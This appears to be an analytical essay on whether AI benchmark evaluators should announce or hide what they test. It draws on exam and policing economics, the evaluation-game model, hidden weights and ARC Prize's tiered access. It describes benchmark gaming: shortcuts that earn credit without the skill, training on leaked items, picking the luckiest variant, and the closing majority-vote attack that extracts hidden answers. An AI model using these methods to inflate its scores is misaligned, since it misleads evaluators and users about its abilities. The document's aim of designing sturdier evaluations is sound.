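Hernández and Neeman (2022), in *How Bayesian Persuasion Can Help Reduce Illegal Parking*, reach the same kind of answer for a city with too few parking inspectors. A driver parks illegally if the chance of a fine is below one third, and an inspector is nearby a quarter of the time. Telling drivers nothing deters nobody, while telling each driver truthfully whether an inspector is near deters a quarter of them. The city can deter three quarters of them by sending the message "high risk" whenever an inspector is near and also in two thirds of the other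 cases. An inspector is then near in exactly a third of the cases where a driver gets the message, which is enough to deter the driver.

This works only if the city sticks to its announced policy and knows the driver's threshold. An evaluator would find both conditions hard to meet. Once developers have prepared 24 skills, the evaluator could save money by testing fewer of them, and developers who noticed would stop believing its announcements. The evaluator also has to estimate the learning cost well. If V turns out to be 2.1 instead of 2, developers told to expect 24 skills will prepare none of them. Declaring 20 would be safer, because it raises the expected loss to 2.5.

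### When costs vary

Learning costs differ between skills and between learners. Lazear describes them with a distribution J(V), the share of cases in which learning costs less than V, and its density j(V). The evaluator declares a share q of the n skills testable and rules out the rest. If q = m/n, the learner knows exactly which skills the test will cover. If q = 1, any skill might come up. The expected penalty for leaving a declared skill unlearned is

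X = K·m / (q·n)

and a learner acquires the skill if V < X. Let γ be the value to society of one learned skill. The damage at a given expected penalty is the net value of the skills that go unlearned:

S(X) = ∫ (γ − V) j(V) dV, taken from V = X upwards

Total damage adds up the declared and undeclared skills:

D(q) = n·[q·S(X) + (1 − q)·S(0)]

Whatever q is, the average penalty over all n skills stays at Km/n, because X falls as q rises. The evaluator is only choosing how to distribute a fixed amount of pressure. If S is concave, a small penalty does little and each further increase does more, so the evaluator should concentrate the pressure and announce. If S is convex, the first bit of pressure achieves the most, so it should spread the pressure over everything and keep the questions secret. The derivative contains both effects:

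dD/dq = n·[S(X) − S(0) − X·S′(X)]

The term S(X) − S(0) is negative and represents the reduction in damage from bringing one more skill under the test. The last term, −X·S′(X), is positive and represents the harm from weakening the penalty on skills that the test already covers. Announcing is best if the whole expression is positive for every q, and secrecy is best if it is negative for every q. The expression can also cross zero at an intermediate q, typically when most learning costs cluster around one value. The earlier case in which every skill cost 2 is an extreme example, with a best share of about a quarter.

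Lazear illustrates the two extremes with costs between 0 and 1, 100 skills, 10 questions, K = 0.5 and γ = 2. In one case, most skills have high costs, with density 2V, so J(X) = X². In the other, most have low costs, with density 2 − 2V, so J(X) = 2X − X². The number of skills learned is qn·J(X), and the average test score is J(X).

| Skills declared testable | Expected penalty | Mostly costly: skills learned | Mostly costly: score | Mostly cheap: skills learned | Mostly cheap: score |
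|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (announced) | 0.5 | 2.5 | 25% | 7.5 | 75% |
| 25 | 0.2 | 1 | 4% | 9 | 36% |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1% | 9.5 | 19% |
| 100 (secret) | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25% | 9.75 | 9.75% |

Announcing produces ten times as much learning as secrecy when most skills are hard to learn, but secrecy produces 30% more when most are easy. The values in Lazear's graphs fit a simpler measure of damage, which counts the full γ for every unlearned skill and ignores the effort saved by not learning it. The two measures agree on which policy is better in both cases.

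The two measures can disagree when costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Learners then acquire five skills under every policy, so the policies tie on the simpler measure. But under secrecy they learn only skills that cost less than 0.05, whereas if the skills are announced, they learn some that cost almost 0.5. Secrecy is therefore better once the cost of learning is subtracted.

As the score columns show, announcing what will be tested raises the score in both cases, so an evaluator who judged disclosure by its effect on scores would always announce. But when most skills take little effort to learn, announcing reduces the number of skills learned from 9.75 to 7.5, even though it raises the score from 9.75% to 75%.

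Scores under different policies are still useful, because each gives the value of J at a different penalty. Lazear suggests estimating the cost distribution from how the average and spread of scores change with the amount of disclosure. This seems feasible with thousands of pupils, but the estimate would be rough with a dozen AI developers that change their methods between releases.

### Unlikely questions

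Lazear's scheme gives undeclared skills no chance of appearing on the test. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) show in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* that this is generally a mistake. They study how police should divide their attention among people who look equally likely to offend. In their opening example, half of 100 citizens will commit a crime unless they are certain to be caught, and the police can check 50 people. If the police check people at random, the crime rate is 50%. If they instead announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes, who make up half the population, the rate falls to 25%.

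Their general result is that the police never need more than two levels of attention, but the lower level can be above zero. For a test, they suggest telling students that some of the material is less likely to come up, without ruling it out.

Suppose half of the 100 skills cost 0.3 to learn and half cost 2, with ten questions and K = 5 as before.

| Policy | Skills learned |
|---|---|
| Declare 24 skills testable and rule out the rest | 24 |
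| Draw the ten questions from all 100 skills | 50 |
| Name ten priority skills, give them 4.5 questions on average, and spread the rest over the other 90 | 55 |
| Draw four questions from the 50 cheap skills and six from 14 named costly ones | 64 |

The evaluator can use the policy with priority skills without knowing which skills are harder to learn. The penalty on the ten priority skills is 2.25, so the learner acquires all of them. The penalty on the other 90 is just over 0.3, which is enough to make the learner acquire the easier half.

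An evaluator who can tell which skills are hard to train does better still by naming those and staying vague about the easy ones. Lazear gives teachers similar advice, because students will skip the hardest material unless they know that it is likely to be on the exam. Naming skills also lets the evaluator favour those with the highest social value, as a city might post its police on the most crowded roads.

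### How many questions to ask

So far the number of questions has been fixed. Lazear next lets the evaluator choose it, at a total cost t(m) that rises faster and faster. The evaluator should add questions until the last one costs as much as the damage it prevents:

t′(m) = −K·S′(X)

When it is best to declare only part of the subject, the best penalty X doesn't depend on the number of questions, m, so the declared share grows in proportion to m. If every skill costs 2 and K is 5, ten questions can cover up to 25 skills, 20 can cover 50, and 40 can cover all 100. Once all 100 are covered, the evaluator no longer has to narrow the subject, and more questions add no incentive.

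Cheaper testing strengthens the case for keeping the tested skills secret. The cost of testing limits the number of questions, and a test with few questions has to concentrate them on a few skills that developers know about.

### Who decides what a failure costs

The loss K is the hardest part of the model to carry over to AI. Lazear mostly takes it as given, which is reasonable when a teacher's employment contract sets the penalty. The employer can then keep everything testable and set K = γn/m, so that the expected penalty for skipping a skill equals its social value. With γ = 3, 100 skills and ten questions, K is 30, and teachers cover every skill that costs less than 3, which are exactly the skills worth teaching. A government department that buys AI models could write penalties like this into a contract, but the publisher of a public leaderboard can't impose them.

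When outsiders set the loss, its size depends on what they infer from the answers. Lazear defines K in this case as the extra productivity an employer expects from someone with one more correct answer. He doesn't work out how announcing the questions would change K, but a rough calculation suggests the effect could be large.

Suppose customers value each skill in a model at 0.5. On a secret test of ten skills out of 100, one more correct answer suggests that the model has about ten more skills overall, so it is worth 5. On an announced test, one more correct answer may be evidence of only that skill, so it is worth 0.5. A developer with a learning cost of 2 would pay it to avoid a loss of 5 but not a loss of 0.5. Announcing the test may therefore lead to no learning if customers understand what the evaluator has disclosed.

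This is the extreme case. Lazear points out that a correct answer is also evidence of general ability, so customers might still be impressed by a developer that mastered ten difficult announced skills. A leaderboard also ranks the highest score first, whether or not its readers discount the result. Disclosure is therefore more likely to produce learning when the reward for a score is larger than the tested skills alone would justify, as it probably is on famous benchmarks.

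Raising the reward also makes a test harder to keep secret. Lazear expects people to try harder to find out what the test will contain when the reward is larger, so a secret test with a large reward tends to become an announced one.

### Applying the model to AI developers

For a coding benchmark, the quantities would mean roughly the following.

| Symbol | Meaning for a coding benchmark |
|---|---|
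| n | The programming skills that users need |
| m | The number of those skills that the evaluator can test reliably in one round |
| K | The customers, investment or prestige that a developer loses by failing on a tested skill |
| V | The developer's cost of teaching the skill, minus any benefit that it would get from the skill without a test |

V can be negative. Lazear allows for teachers who would teach some material without outside incentives, and a developer likewise has its own reasons to build skills that its paying customers use every day. The more such skills a subject contains, the stronger the case for secrecy.

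Other skills are expensive to train, such as those tested by the items that Haupt and colleagues found to respond best to pretraining. Skills probably also cost more to train if they require examples written by experts, or if no program can tell a good answer from a bad one. Working out what a vague request calls for has both problems. An evaluator that wants developers to invest in this skill should describe it in detail and promise to test it. Practice problems are plentiful for familiar bug fixes in popular languages, so there the evaluator can name just the general subject and draw test items from all of it.

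Training costs also differ between developers. Lazear notes that primary-school teachers hand out the exact words for Friday's spelling test, while graduate students may know only the general area of an exam. He attributes this to learning being harder for the children. A large AI company is like the graduate students, and a small team with little computing power is like the children. Since both appear on the same leaderboard, a disclosure policy that motivates one may be wrong for the other. The policy may also need to change over time. When every model fails at something, a narrow and predictable test gives developers a goal they can afford to train for. Once the necessary methods are widely known and V has fallen, the same test motivates less learning than a broader one would, and the evaluator should widen the range.

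An evaluator also has more reason to announce what the questions will cover when answers are expensive to grade. If a program checks the answers, the evaluator can ask hundreds of questions drawn from the whole subject. If experienced programmers have to review each answer, the evaluator can ask only a few.

Lazear also assumes that learning one skill doesn't make another easier or harder to learn, which he calls unrealistic, since algebra makes calculus easier. His assumption that a developer has to acquire a skill to get credit for it is much more dangerous for AI benchmarks.

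### Naming the skill but not the question

When a child memorises the ten words announced for a spelling test, that is almost the same as learning the skill being tested, because the child can now spell those words. But a model that has memorised the fixes for ten announced software bugs may be unable to repair an eleventh.

Let c be the effort required for a shortcut that earns credit without the skill. A developer facing an announced question learns the skill only if V is below both K and c. In the example with n = 100, m = 10, K = 5 and V = 2, a developer with a shortcut at c = 0.4 uses it on all ten questions, scores 100% and learns nothing. Without shortcuts, announcing was better than secrecy only for skills with V between 0.5 and 5. Any shortcut with c below 0.5 eliminates the advantage over that whole range.

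Schools have found shortcuts too. Jacob and Levitt (2002), in *Rotten Apples*, developed a method to detect cheating teachers from unexpected jumps in scores and suspicious patterns in a class's answers. Other schools changed who took the test, which can raise a school's average without teaching students anything more. Figlio (2005), in *Testing, Crime and Punishment*, examined 41,803 incidents in which two students were suspended. Schools always punished low-performing students more harshly than high-performing ones, but the gap widened considerably around the time of the tests, and only in grades that took them.

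The Belgian police have a partial remedy for the shortcut problem. According to Eeckhout and colleagues, they announce that they will check speeds on a certain stretch of highway during a certain six-hour period, but generally hide the radar machine and don't reveal which direction it covers. Otherwise drivers could brake just before the machine and speed up again afterwards. An evaluator can do the same by announcing the kind of task and writing new items for the test. Developers can then train for the task without training on the test items. This restores much of the case for announcing costly skills, as long as the items vary enough that developers need the skill to do well.

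### Evidence from roads

Eeckhout and colleagues also used the Belgian announcements to measure how drivers respond, drawing on police records from the province of Eastern Flanders for 2000 to 2003. An announcement raised a driver's estimated chance of a speed check at least 14-fold, from around 1% or 2% to between 20% and 24%. Speeding fell modestly in comparison, by between 1.9% and 18.7%, depending on the road and the statistical model. On the smallest of the three highways, the effect was indistinguishable from zero once the researchers accounted for traffic, dates and similar factors.

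Speeding did not fall on the other roads on announcement days, which fits a model in which drivers respond only where they expect a check. When the police received money for more tickets, they did much what they should do according to the theory. They increased announced checks from 66 in 2000 to 337 in 2002, while the chance of a check during an announced period stayed roughly the same.

However, the data don't establish that the announcements reduced speeding overall. The police recorded speeds only where a radar machine was running, so nobody knows how many drivers sped elsewhere, or how many would have sped if the police had used the same resources in secret.

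A randomised trial in the Indian state of Rajasthan came closer to testing the overall effect. According to the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *Neighborhood* summary, 147 police stations ran evening checkpoints for drunk drivers, and 76 others served as controls. Some of the 147 always used the same high-risk location, while others moved their checkpoints at random among three. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2019) reports that where the police moved their checkpoints around, accidents at night fell by 17% and deaths at night by 25%. Checkpoints that stayed in one place made no significant difference to either.

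The police didn't need to announce the fixed checkpoints, because drivers learned where they were. In the trial's registration, Banerjee (2017) estimates that the best policy would place half of the checks on roads that initially had less drunk driving. Drivers presumably used those roads to avoid the checkpoints. The Belgian drivers had less opportunity to avoid checks, because the alternative to the highway was a slow country road with traffic lights. Eeckhout and colleagues' theory requires that people cannot easily move from the closely watched group to the other one.

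An AI developer whose model would do badly on one announced benchmark can often advertise its result on another. In that respect developers resemble the drivers in Rajasthan, and an evaluator should expect a predictable test to lose some of its effect once they have had time to adjust. A research brief from the Cato Institute (2022) warns against judging enforcement policies in general by their first results, before people have adapted. It also reports that, in theory, random audits do better than predictable ones when checking is costly and people can hide what they do.

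Some evidence also suggests that concentrating enforcement works better than spreading it thinly. Hernández and Neeman cite a 1974 experiment in Kansas City, where doubling police patrols across large areas had almost no measurable effect on street crime. Two decades later, researchers in Minneapolis doubled patrols only at small "hot spots", and total crime there fell by 6% to 13%. Lazear's concave case, in which there is little response until the pressure at a given place is high, would predict this. Nobody seems to have measured how AI developers' responses vary with pressure.

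If a benchmark is run repeatedly, its designers also have to decide whether to tell developers the date of the next test. *Timing of Inspections Predictable* studies an employer who inspects a worker's progress over time. It finds that regular inspections are best if the worker's effort mainly brings a breakthrough sooner, and random ones are best if it mainly delays a breakdown. By analogy, a fixed schedule would suit a benchmark for an ability that no model has yet, and surprise tests would suit one that checks whether new models keep the abilities of earlier versions.

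## Drawing hidden tasks at random

Lazear's police know every mile of the road, but an AI evaluator hasn't thought of every task that matters to users, and it has no test data for some of the tasks it has thought of. Developers often know more, because they see what their customers ask for, and many have private tests that outsiders never use. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong and colleagues ask how an evaluator with a short list of tasks can get a developer to train for everything on a longer list, and they propose hiding which tasks the evaluator will score.

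### The evaluation game

The game has one evaluator and one developer. F is the set of all tasks that matter, and a task can be anything from a single prompt to a whole dataset. f(θ) is the score of model θ on task f, and µ(f) is that task's share of real use. The evaluator wants a model that does well on average across real use:

u(θ) = Σ µ(f)·f(θ)

The evaluator can test only some of the tasks in F. The developer knows about a different selection, which may overlap with the evaluator's, and some tasks are unknown to both.

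The evaluator first announces how it will choose tasks and compute the score. The developer then picks a model. Finally, the evaluator selects the tasks and publishes the score, which is the developer's entire reward.

If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, nothing outside the list affects the developer's reward. Truong and colleagues prove that such a test can always fail if it leaves anything out. A model that doesn't get the top score on the published tasks might be outstanding at an omitted task that matters more to users than all the others combined. Society would want this model, but the developer has no reason to build it. The proof shows only that failure is possible. Where skills support each other, training for a published list may serve users quite well.

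The evaluator can instead keep its list of tasks secret, draw one at random and publish the score on that task. The developer has to guess which task will be drawn. Let π̃(f) be the probability it gives to task f. Its best choice is the model θ with the highest expected score, Σ π̃(f)·f(θ), so it trains for every task that it thinks might come up.

Suppose users need four coding skills equally: repairing Python, repairing Java, reviewing code and working out vague requests. Each skill is scored from 0 to 1, and the developer's limited capacity means the squares of its four scores can add up to at most 1. The evaluator has items only for the Python and Java repairs.

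| What the developer expects the test to cover | Score on each kind of repair | Score on each other skill | Average for users | Loss compared with the best model | Upper bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only repairs, because the list is public | 0.71 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 2.0 |
| Each repair skill 40%, each other skill 10% | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 1.2 |
| Each repair skill 30%, each other skill 20% | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.4 |
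| All four skills 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The developer trains for code review and vague requests because it can't rule out being tested on them, even though the evaluator could never have tested them. In effect the evaluator is bluffing, which works best when the developer overestimates how much the evaluator knows. The bluff doesn't get the developer to train for tasks it has never thought of.

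The last column of the table comes from the paper's main guarantee:

max u(θ) − u(θ_M) ≤ 4B·TV(µ, π̃)

Here θ_M is the model that the developer chooses, and B is the largest possible difference between any two models on any one task. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between µ and π̃. It is 0 if the developer expects exactly the mix of tasks that users need and 1 if the two mixes share no tasks. The guarantee means that users lose little if the developer's guess about the test is close to the mix they need. No loss can exceed B, so the guarantee is informative only if TV is below a quarter. In the table, where B is 1, it is uninformative for the first two rows, although the actual losses are modest.

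Keeping the tasks secret matters more than drawing them at random. The expected score on one randomly drawn task equals the average score over the evaluator's whole hidden list, so a developer that cares only about its expected score would train the same way whether the evaluator scored one task or all of them. Scoring a small sample becomes useful when the evaluator runs the test repeatedly, because each round exposes fewer tasks.

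The game also leaves out the option not to study, which Lazear's students have. The developer always uses its full capacity and decides only where to use it, so the game doesn't weaken Lazear's case for announcing skills that are hard to learn.

### Noise against leakage

One random task makes a poor leaderboard. If the evaluator averages k tasks drawn from a pool of N, and σ² is the variance of the model's scores across the pool, the variance of the published score is

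(σ²/k) × (N − k)/(N − 1)

More tasks give a steadier score but tell the developer more. In the repeated version of the game, the developer sees the tasks used in each round and updates its guess. Truong and colleagues assume that it starts with exactly the right idea of what users need, and that this initial belief carries as much weight as |F| observed tasks, where |F| is the number of tasks in F. After t rounds of k tasks each, the evidence from past tests makes up a share kt/(kt + |F|) of its belief. The loss to users is then at most

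4B·kt/(kt + |F|)

With 1,000 tasks in F and 10 tasks per round, the developer has seen 100 tasks after 10 rounds. The bound is 4 × 100/1,100, or 0.36B. It passes B at about round 33 and says nothing from then on. (A more careful version of the proof gives 2B in place of 4B, which would halve the figure for round 10 and keep the bound informative until round 100.)

The actual loss may be lower than the bound, because the bound covers the worst case, where the tasks on past tests have nothing in common with what users need. If the evaluator's pool matches those needs well, a developer that learns the pool does little harm.

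The next table shows the trade-off between the two problems for a pool of 100 tasks, again with 1,000 tasks in F. A model's scores on the 100 tasks have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points.

| Tasks per round | Standard deviation of the published score | Bound on the loss after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 points | 0.04B |
| 10 | 9 points | 0.36B |
| 30 | 4.6 points | 0.92B |
| 100 (the whole pool) | 0 | none, since the formula gives more than B |

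With only one task per round, leaderboard rankings would depend mostly on luck. Giving every model the same task would help, because an unusually hard task would then lower all the scores, but a model would still be at a disadvantage if the task happened to test its one weakness.

To escape the trade-off, the evaluator has to change what its pool covers. Replacing used items with new ones of the same kind isn't enough, because the developer is learning which kinds of task appear. In the paper's model of correction, the evaluator finds a neglected kind of task before each round and moves a share ρ of the test towards it. The original bias is then multiplied by 1 − ρ each round. At ρ = 0.1, it takes 22 rounds to fall to a tenth of its starting size, and some bias always remains because each correction is slightly biased too. Truong and colleagues suggest that evaluators use users' failure reports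 and regular coverage audits to find gaps in the pool.

Correction also makes the developer's old observations go out of date, so the evaluator can afford to reveal more. Adding the variance of the score to a simplified bound on the long-run loss gives a cost per round of

L(k) = σ²/k + k/(ρ|F| + k)

which is lowest at

k* = σρ|F| / (√(ρ|F|) − σ)

as long as ρ|F| is greater than σ². For σ = 0.3, ρ = 0.1 and 1,000 tasks, k* is about 3. This treats a unit of variance as exactly as bad as a unit of lost value to users. An evaluator whose readers want a stable ranking would probably use many more than three tasks.

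### Two simulations

Truong and colleagues tested the game on data from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They fitted a statistical model that used eight underlying skills to explain 48 models' answers to 13,542 items. From this they built a pool of 400 tasks, but the evaluator had only the 90 that required four skills or fewer. A simulated developer divided a fixed capacity among all eight skills.

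The developer trained only for the four visible skills when the evaluator published its tasks, no matter how many it published. When the tasks were hidden, a developer that knew about all eight skills and could practise on enough tasks came close to the best possible result for users. Hiding the tasks helped less when the developer knew about fewer of the skills.

Truong and colleagues also ran the game for 200 rounds. Without correction, the loss to users kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator used more tasks per round. With ρ at 0.1 or 0.2, the loss rose at first and then declined, and it was smaller when correction was faster. The total losses labelled on their map of the results range from 0.087 to 7.8 over the 200 rounds. Outcomes were worst when the evaluator showed many tasks and correction was slow, and they say many benchmarks operate this way by default.

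The formula for k* did less well. It recommended about 10 tasks per round at ρ = 0.01 and about 12 at ρ = 0.1, but the best numbers in the simulation were 3 and 34. At the faster rate this error mattered little, because the total cost was nearly flat over a wide range. The researchers set σ to 1.41 for this check, far above 0.5, the maximum for scores between 0 and 1.

Only the skill structure in this experiment is real. The simulated developer reacts to secrecy as the theory predicts, so the results test the algebra, not how AI companies behave.

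Dave and colleagues, an overlapping group, built a more complex simulation in which six AI companies compete for customers and investors over 40 rounds while an evaluator scores them on up to 13 benchmarks. They compared making every benchmark public with making every benchmark private, and measured the gap between a model's score on a benchmark and the satisfaction of the users whose needs best matched it. When language models made the companies' decisions, keeping the benchmarks private narrowed the gap on 10 of them and widened it on three.

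In runs where simple rules made the companies' decisions, 93% to 96% of the improvement came from scoring the same abilities with different weights. On 11 of the 13 benchmarks, private testing had no detectable effect on the abilities the companies built. These runs aren't a fair test of the evaluation game, because the rule-driven companies couldn't tell a private benchmark from a public one. But they show that a hidden test can look more trustworthy without improving anyone's training.

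It can also look less honest. One of the three benchmarks where the gap widened, Clinical Reasoning, mainly tests medical knowledge. The private version gave more credit for general reasoning, which the simulated models were already good at, so scores rose although the models served their users no better. An evaluator that writes a hidden version of a test therefore has to check that it tests the same skills as the original, in the same proportions.

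### Hiding the weights

An evaluator can also publish everything it measures and hide only how much each measurement counts. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) studied such a scheme, in which an employer tells employees that it will choose at random between two sets of weights. Truong, Wang and colleagues apply the idea to leaderboards in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*

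Suppose a coding benchmark has two parts, and a developer can gain ten points in total, divided between them however it likes. A coin toss decides which part the evaluator counts at 80% and which at 20%. A developer that puts all ten points into one part scores either 8 or 2, while one that divides them evenly always scores 5. Both plans average 5, so a developer that dislikes risk prefers to divide the points evenly. If the evaluator had instead announced equal weights, both plans would score 5, and the developer would specialise in whichever part it found easier.

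Ederer, Holden and Meyer show that random weights can do better than any published weights if the agent dislikes risk and knows better than the principal which work comes easily to it. Both conditions seem plausible for AI developers. Everyone knows what the test measures in their scheme, so it needs less secrecy than the evaluation game but can't encourage skills that the evaluator doesn't measure. It also works only if the agent dislikes risk, whereas the hidden draw broadens training even for a developer that is indifferent to risk.

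Rewards for rank could spoil either design. In the coin-toss example, suppose nine developers divide their points evenly and score 5. A tenth that puts everything into one part takes first place half the time. If first place is worth far more than second, this gamble is attractive, and a random test would encourage the specialisation it was supposed to prevent. The evaluation game has a single developer that cares about its score, so we can't use it to judge how serious this problem is. An evaluator could make the gamble less attractive by ranking developers on their average over several draws.

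### Who sees the hidden items

Hidden tests differ mostly in who has access to the items. The nonprofit ARC Prize has published detailed rules for its ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, which come in three sets.

| Set | Who can see the tasks | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Research and practice |
| Semi-private | ARC Prize, and the companies whose servers run the tested models | The verified leaderboard of leading models |
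| Private | A small number of trusted parties | The final ranking in a prize contest |

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the contest's technical report, states that ARC-AGI-2's semi-private and private sets contain 120 tasks each. The contest rules (ARC Prize, 2025) allow only one report of results on the private set, after the contest closes. Entries run without an internet connection, which protects the tasks but excludes any model that exists only on its developer's servers. Most of the best-known commercial models are excluded for this reason, so their public scores come from the less secure semi-private set.

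To test such a model, an evaluator has to send it the full text of every question. The developer doesn't receive the answer key, but it could store all the questions, pay experts to solve them and train on the results. Even someone who only glanced at the logs would learn what kinds of task the test contains, which is the harmful information to leak in the evaluation game.

ARC Prize therefore requires every company whose model it tests to agree to keep no data from the test. It admits that some tasks may leak anyway, which is why it calls them "semi-private". It also releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year and tracks the difference between scores on the public and semi-private sets. Developers can practise on the public tasks, so a shrinking difference may mean that the semi-private ones have leaked, but the difference also shrinks when a model gets nearly everything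 right on both sets.

*NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of questions on Thai law, uses a similar comparison to detect training on its released items. It has a public validation set and a hidden test set of 500 items, and a model that does far better on the public set was probably trained on it. The benchmark also has 672 items in reserve in case the test set leaks.

A developer may be unwilling to promise that it will delete data. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its terms required the company to keep users' data for 30 days, according to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Some evaluators then withheld their private questions from the model, according to deeplearning.ai's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. The rules of *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a test of privacy in agents that operate a computer's screen, allow the private test to be run only if the developer can guarantee that it will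 keep no data or will restrict its use. A hidden benchmark may therefore have no score for a leading model, and a developer whose model would do badly could avoid the test by refusing the terms.

Hidden questions are safer when the evaluator runs the model itself than when it sends the questions to the developer. In the face recognition tests of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), companies submit their algorithms and the institute runs them on images that it keeps secret, often even after the test ends. An evaluator can do the same with any AI model whose weights are available to download. Developers of closed models would have to hand over their weights, which are their most valuable asset, or all the parties would have to agree on a neutral computer they trust to run the test. For these models, a contract is therefore usually the only protection.

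### What secrecy costs

Benchmarks contain mistakes, and those in a hidden test could remain for years because outsiders can't find them. On GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors. Cruz and Aji (2026) recount in *LLM Olympiad* that after other researchers corrected the problems, Llama made eight times as many errors as Claude. The flawed items had hidden a large difference between the two models.

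Outsiders also can't study which questions a model got wrong or check whether a test measures what its name suggests. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) lists two intermediate levels of access: publishing the questions without the answers, and giving the data only to academic researchers. Publishing the questions alone lets outsiders judge whether they are sensible, but it also shows developers every question to prepare for, and developers can produce their own answers.

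Access is rarely equal either. ARC Prize's verified leaderboard accepts commercial models only from companies with revenue above $10 million a month. It reasons that a company of this size has to satisfy many customers and so is less likely to build a model just for the test. A small company with an excellent model can only use the community leaderboard, where ARC Prize doesn't verify results by default. Evaluators with hidden tests have a reason to adopt rules like this, because each additional model they test through an outside server is another chance for a leak.

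Above all, readers have to trust the evaluator, which may have financial ties to the companies it ranks. Scale AI runs a set of private leaderboards called SEAL and also sells training data to AI developers. Its training data could unintentionally resemble its hidden tests, which would give its customers an advantage that outsiders could not detect. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark on which its own models compete. When a developer pays for a test, readers need to know who owns the items, which of them the developer has seen and whether the evaluator has kept some back. If the sponsor has seen the items, its score on them is not comparable with a rival's, even if it never trained on them, because it could have used them to choose between versions of its model.

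ARC Prize also accepts donations from AI companies. It names its donors, gives them no access to the hidden sets, and bars staff with an interest in a company from decisions about testing it. A panel of three outside academics reviews the policy but not every result. These rules reduce the need for trust, but a reader still has to believe that ARC Prize follows them.

### Public design with private content

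In their paper on private benchmarks, Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content secret and publishing its design. The content is the questions, the answer key, the rule for marking answers and the method of adding up the marks. The design is the construct the test is meant to measure, along with the evidence that it does so.

The paper's model is the SAT, the American college entrance exam. The College Board closely guards its live questions but publishes detailed specifications of what the exam covers and studies of how well its scores predict university grades. The paper compares the SAT with four AI benchmarks.

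| Benchmark | Content | Design |
|---|---|---|
| SAT | Secret questions | Detailed specifications and studies of validity |
| NIST's face recognition tests | Secret images | Published protocols, few details of the specific tasks |
| Scale AI's SEAL | Secret questions and thresholds | Broad categories published, specifics secret |
| Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers | New prompts from users, public scoring formula | Open logs and ranking method |
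| HELM | Public, except for some medical items | Fully documented |

*The Benchmark Ceiling (2026)* similarly distinguishes disclosing test items, which speeds up contamination, from disclosing procedures, which makes an evaluator more accountable without exposing questions still in use. GUIGuard-Bench, for example, requires each private result to refer to a fixed version of the data, code, prompts and judge model, so that nobody can quietly change the test between competitors.

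The proposal is sensible, but content and design are not always easy to separate. Truong and colleagues count the method of adding up the marks as content, and they criticise Chatbot Arena for publishing its formula, because developers can optimise for it. But they also say that the public should know how an evaluator derives its scores, and a buyer can hardly use a total without knowing what went into it. One compromise would be to publish the scores on each part of the test and keep only the next round's weights secret, as in the scheme of Ederer, Holden and Meyer.

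A public design conflicts more deeply with the evaluation game, because the game depends on the developer not knowing which skills the evaluator can test. In the four-skill example, an honest statement that the test covers Python and Java repairs would move the developer to the top row of the table, and the average for users would fall to 0.35. A vaguer description, such as "software engineering", would keep the developer guessing, but the evaluator would have no evidence that its scores reflect ability in half of that subject. Publishing the design is still better for a test on which people base important decisions, because a failed bluff also damages the evaluator's credibility. The evaluator can honestly recover most of the incentive if it writes at least a few items for each neglected skill and then announces the whole range.

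Some critics want evaluators to publish everything, since any secret favours whoever has privileged access to it, and to deal with contamination by constantly adding new tests. Others think that models memorise so much that only full secrecy can protect a score. As a compromise, Cruz and Aji suggest a contest modelled on the International Mathematical Olympiad in which the secrecy is temporary.

Before the contest, the organisers publish the rules, the permitted input and output formats, and the limits on time and computing. They keep the problems and their types secret. Developers commit to a fixed version of their model before anybody outside the organising committee sees a task. The organisers also publish a digital fingerprint of the encrypted problem file, so that anyone can check later that they didn't alter it. They then run every model in the same software and publish the problems,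 the code and the scoring. People who write problems may not enter models in the same round, or may do so only behind strict barriers.

A hidden design fits the evaluation game better than a public one, because developers can't prepare for particular kinds of task. Exposing the problems to a developer's servers also matters less, since the model is already fixed and the problems will soon be public. But every contest needs a completely new set of problems, written by experts who get little reward beyond recognition. Once the organisers have released a few sets, developers will start to learn which kinds of problem the organisers prefer, so each contest has to include new kinds of problem as well as new questions.

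## How repeated scoring reveals a hidden test

In the olympiad-style contest that Cruz and Aji propose, the organisers score each model once, but most benchmarks score a developer's models repeatedly. Each score gives the developer a little information about the hidden answers, even if no outsider ever sees a question. This leak is separate from the one in the evaluation game, where developers learn from past tests which kinds of task to expect.

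### The best of a hundred equal models

Suppose a developer makes 100 variants of a model, all equally good, and each has a 50% chance of solving any item. On a test of 1,000 items, the standard error of each variant's score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points

If the variants' errors are independent, the luckiest of the 100 will score about 2.5 standard errors above its true accuracy. Without training on any forbidden data, the developer can then announce a score of 54% for a model that will get 50% on new items of the same kind.

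| Variants tested | Expected best score on 1,000 items | Expected best score on 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 51.3% | 50.4% |
| 10 | 52.4% | 50.8% |
| 100 | 54.0% | 51.3% |
| 1,000 | 55.1% | 51.6% |

The gain from picking the luckiest variant grows slowly with the number of variants tried. Real variants of one model tend to fail on the same items, so the gain is smaller than in the table.

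A developer can do much better by combining the scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on a test with yes-or-no answers. The attacker submits many sets of random guesses, keeps those that score at least 50%, and answers each item by majority vote among them. The kept sets agree with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. By a rough calculation, 100 submissions would bring the score on 1,000 items to about 57%, and 1,000 submissions would bring it to about 71%, even though true ability would still be 50%.

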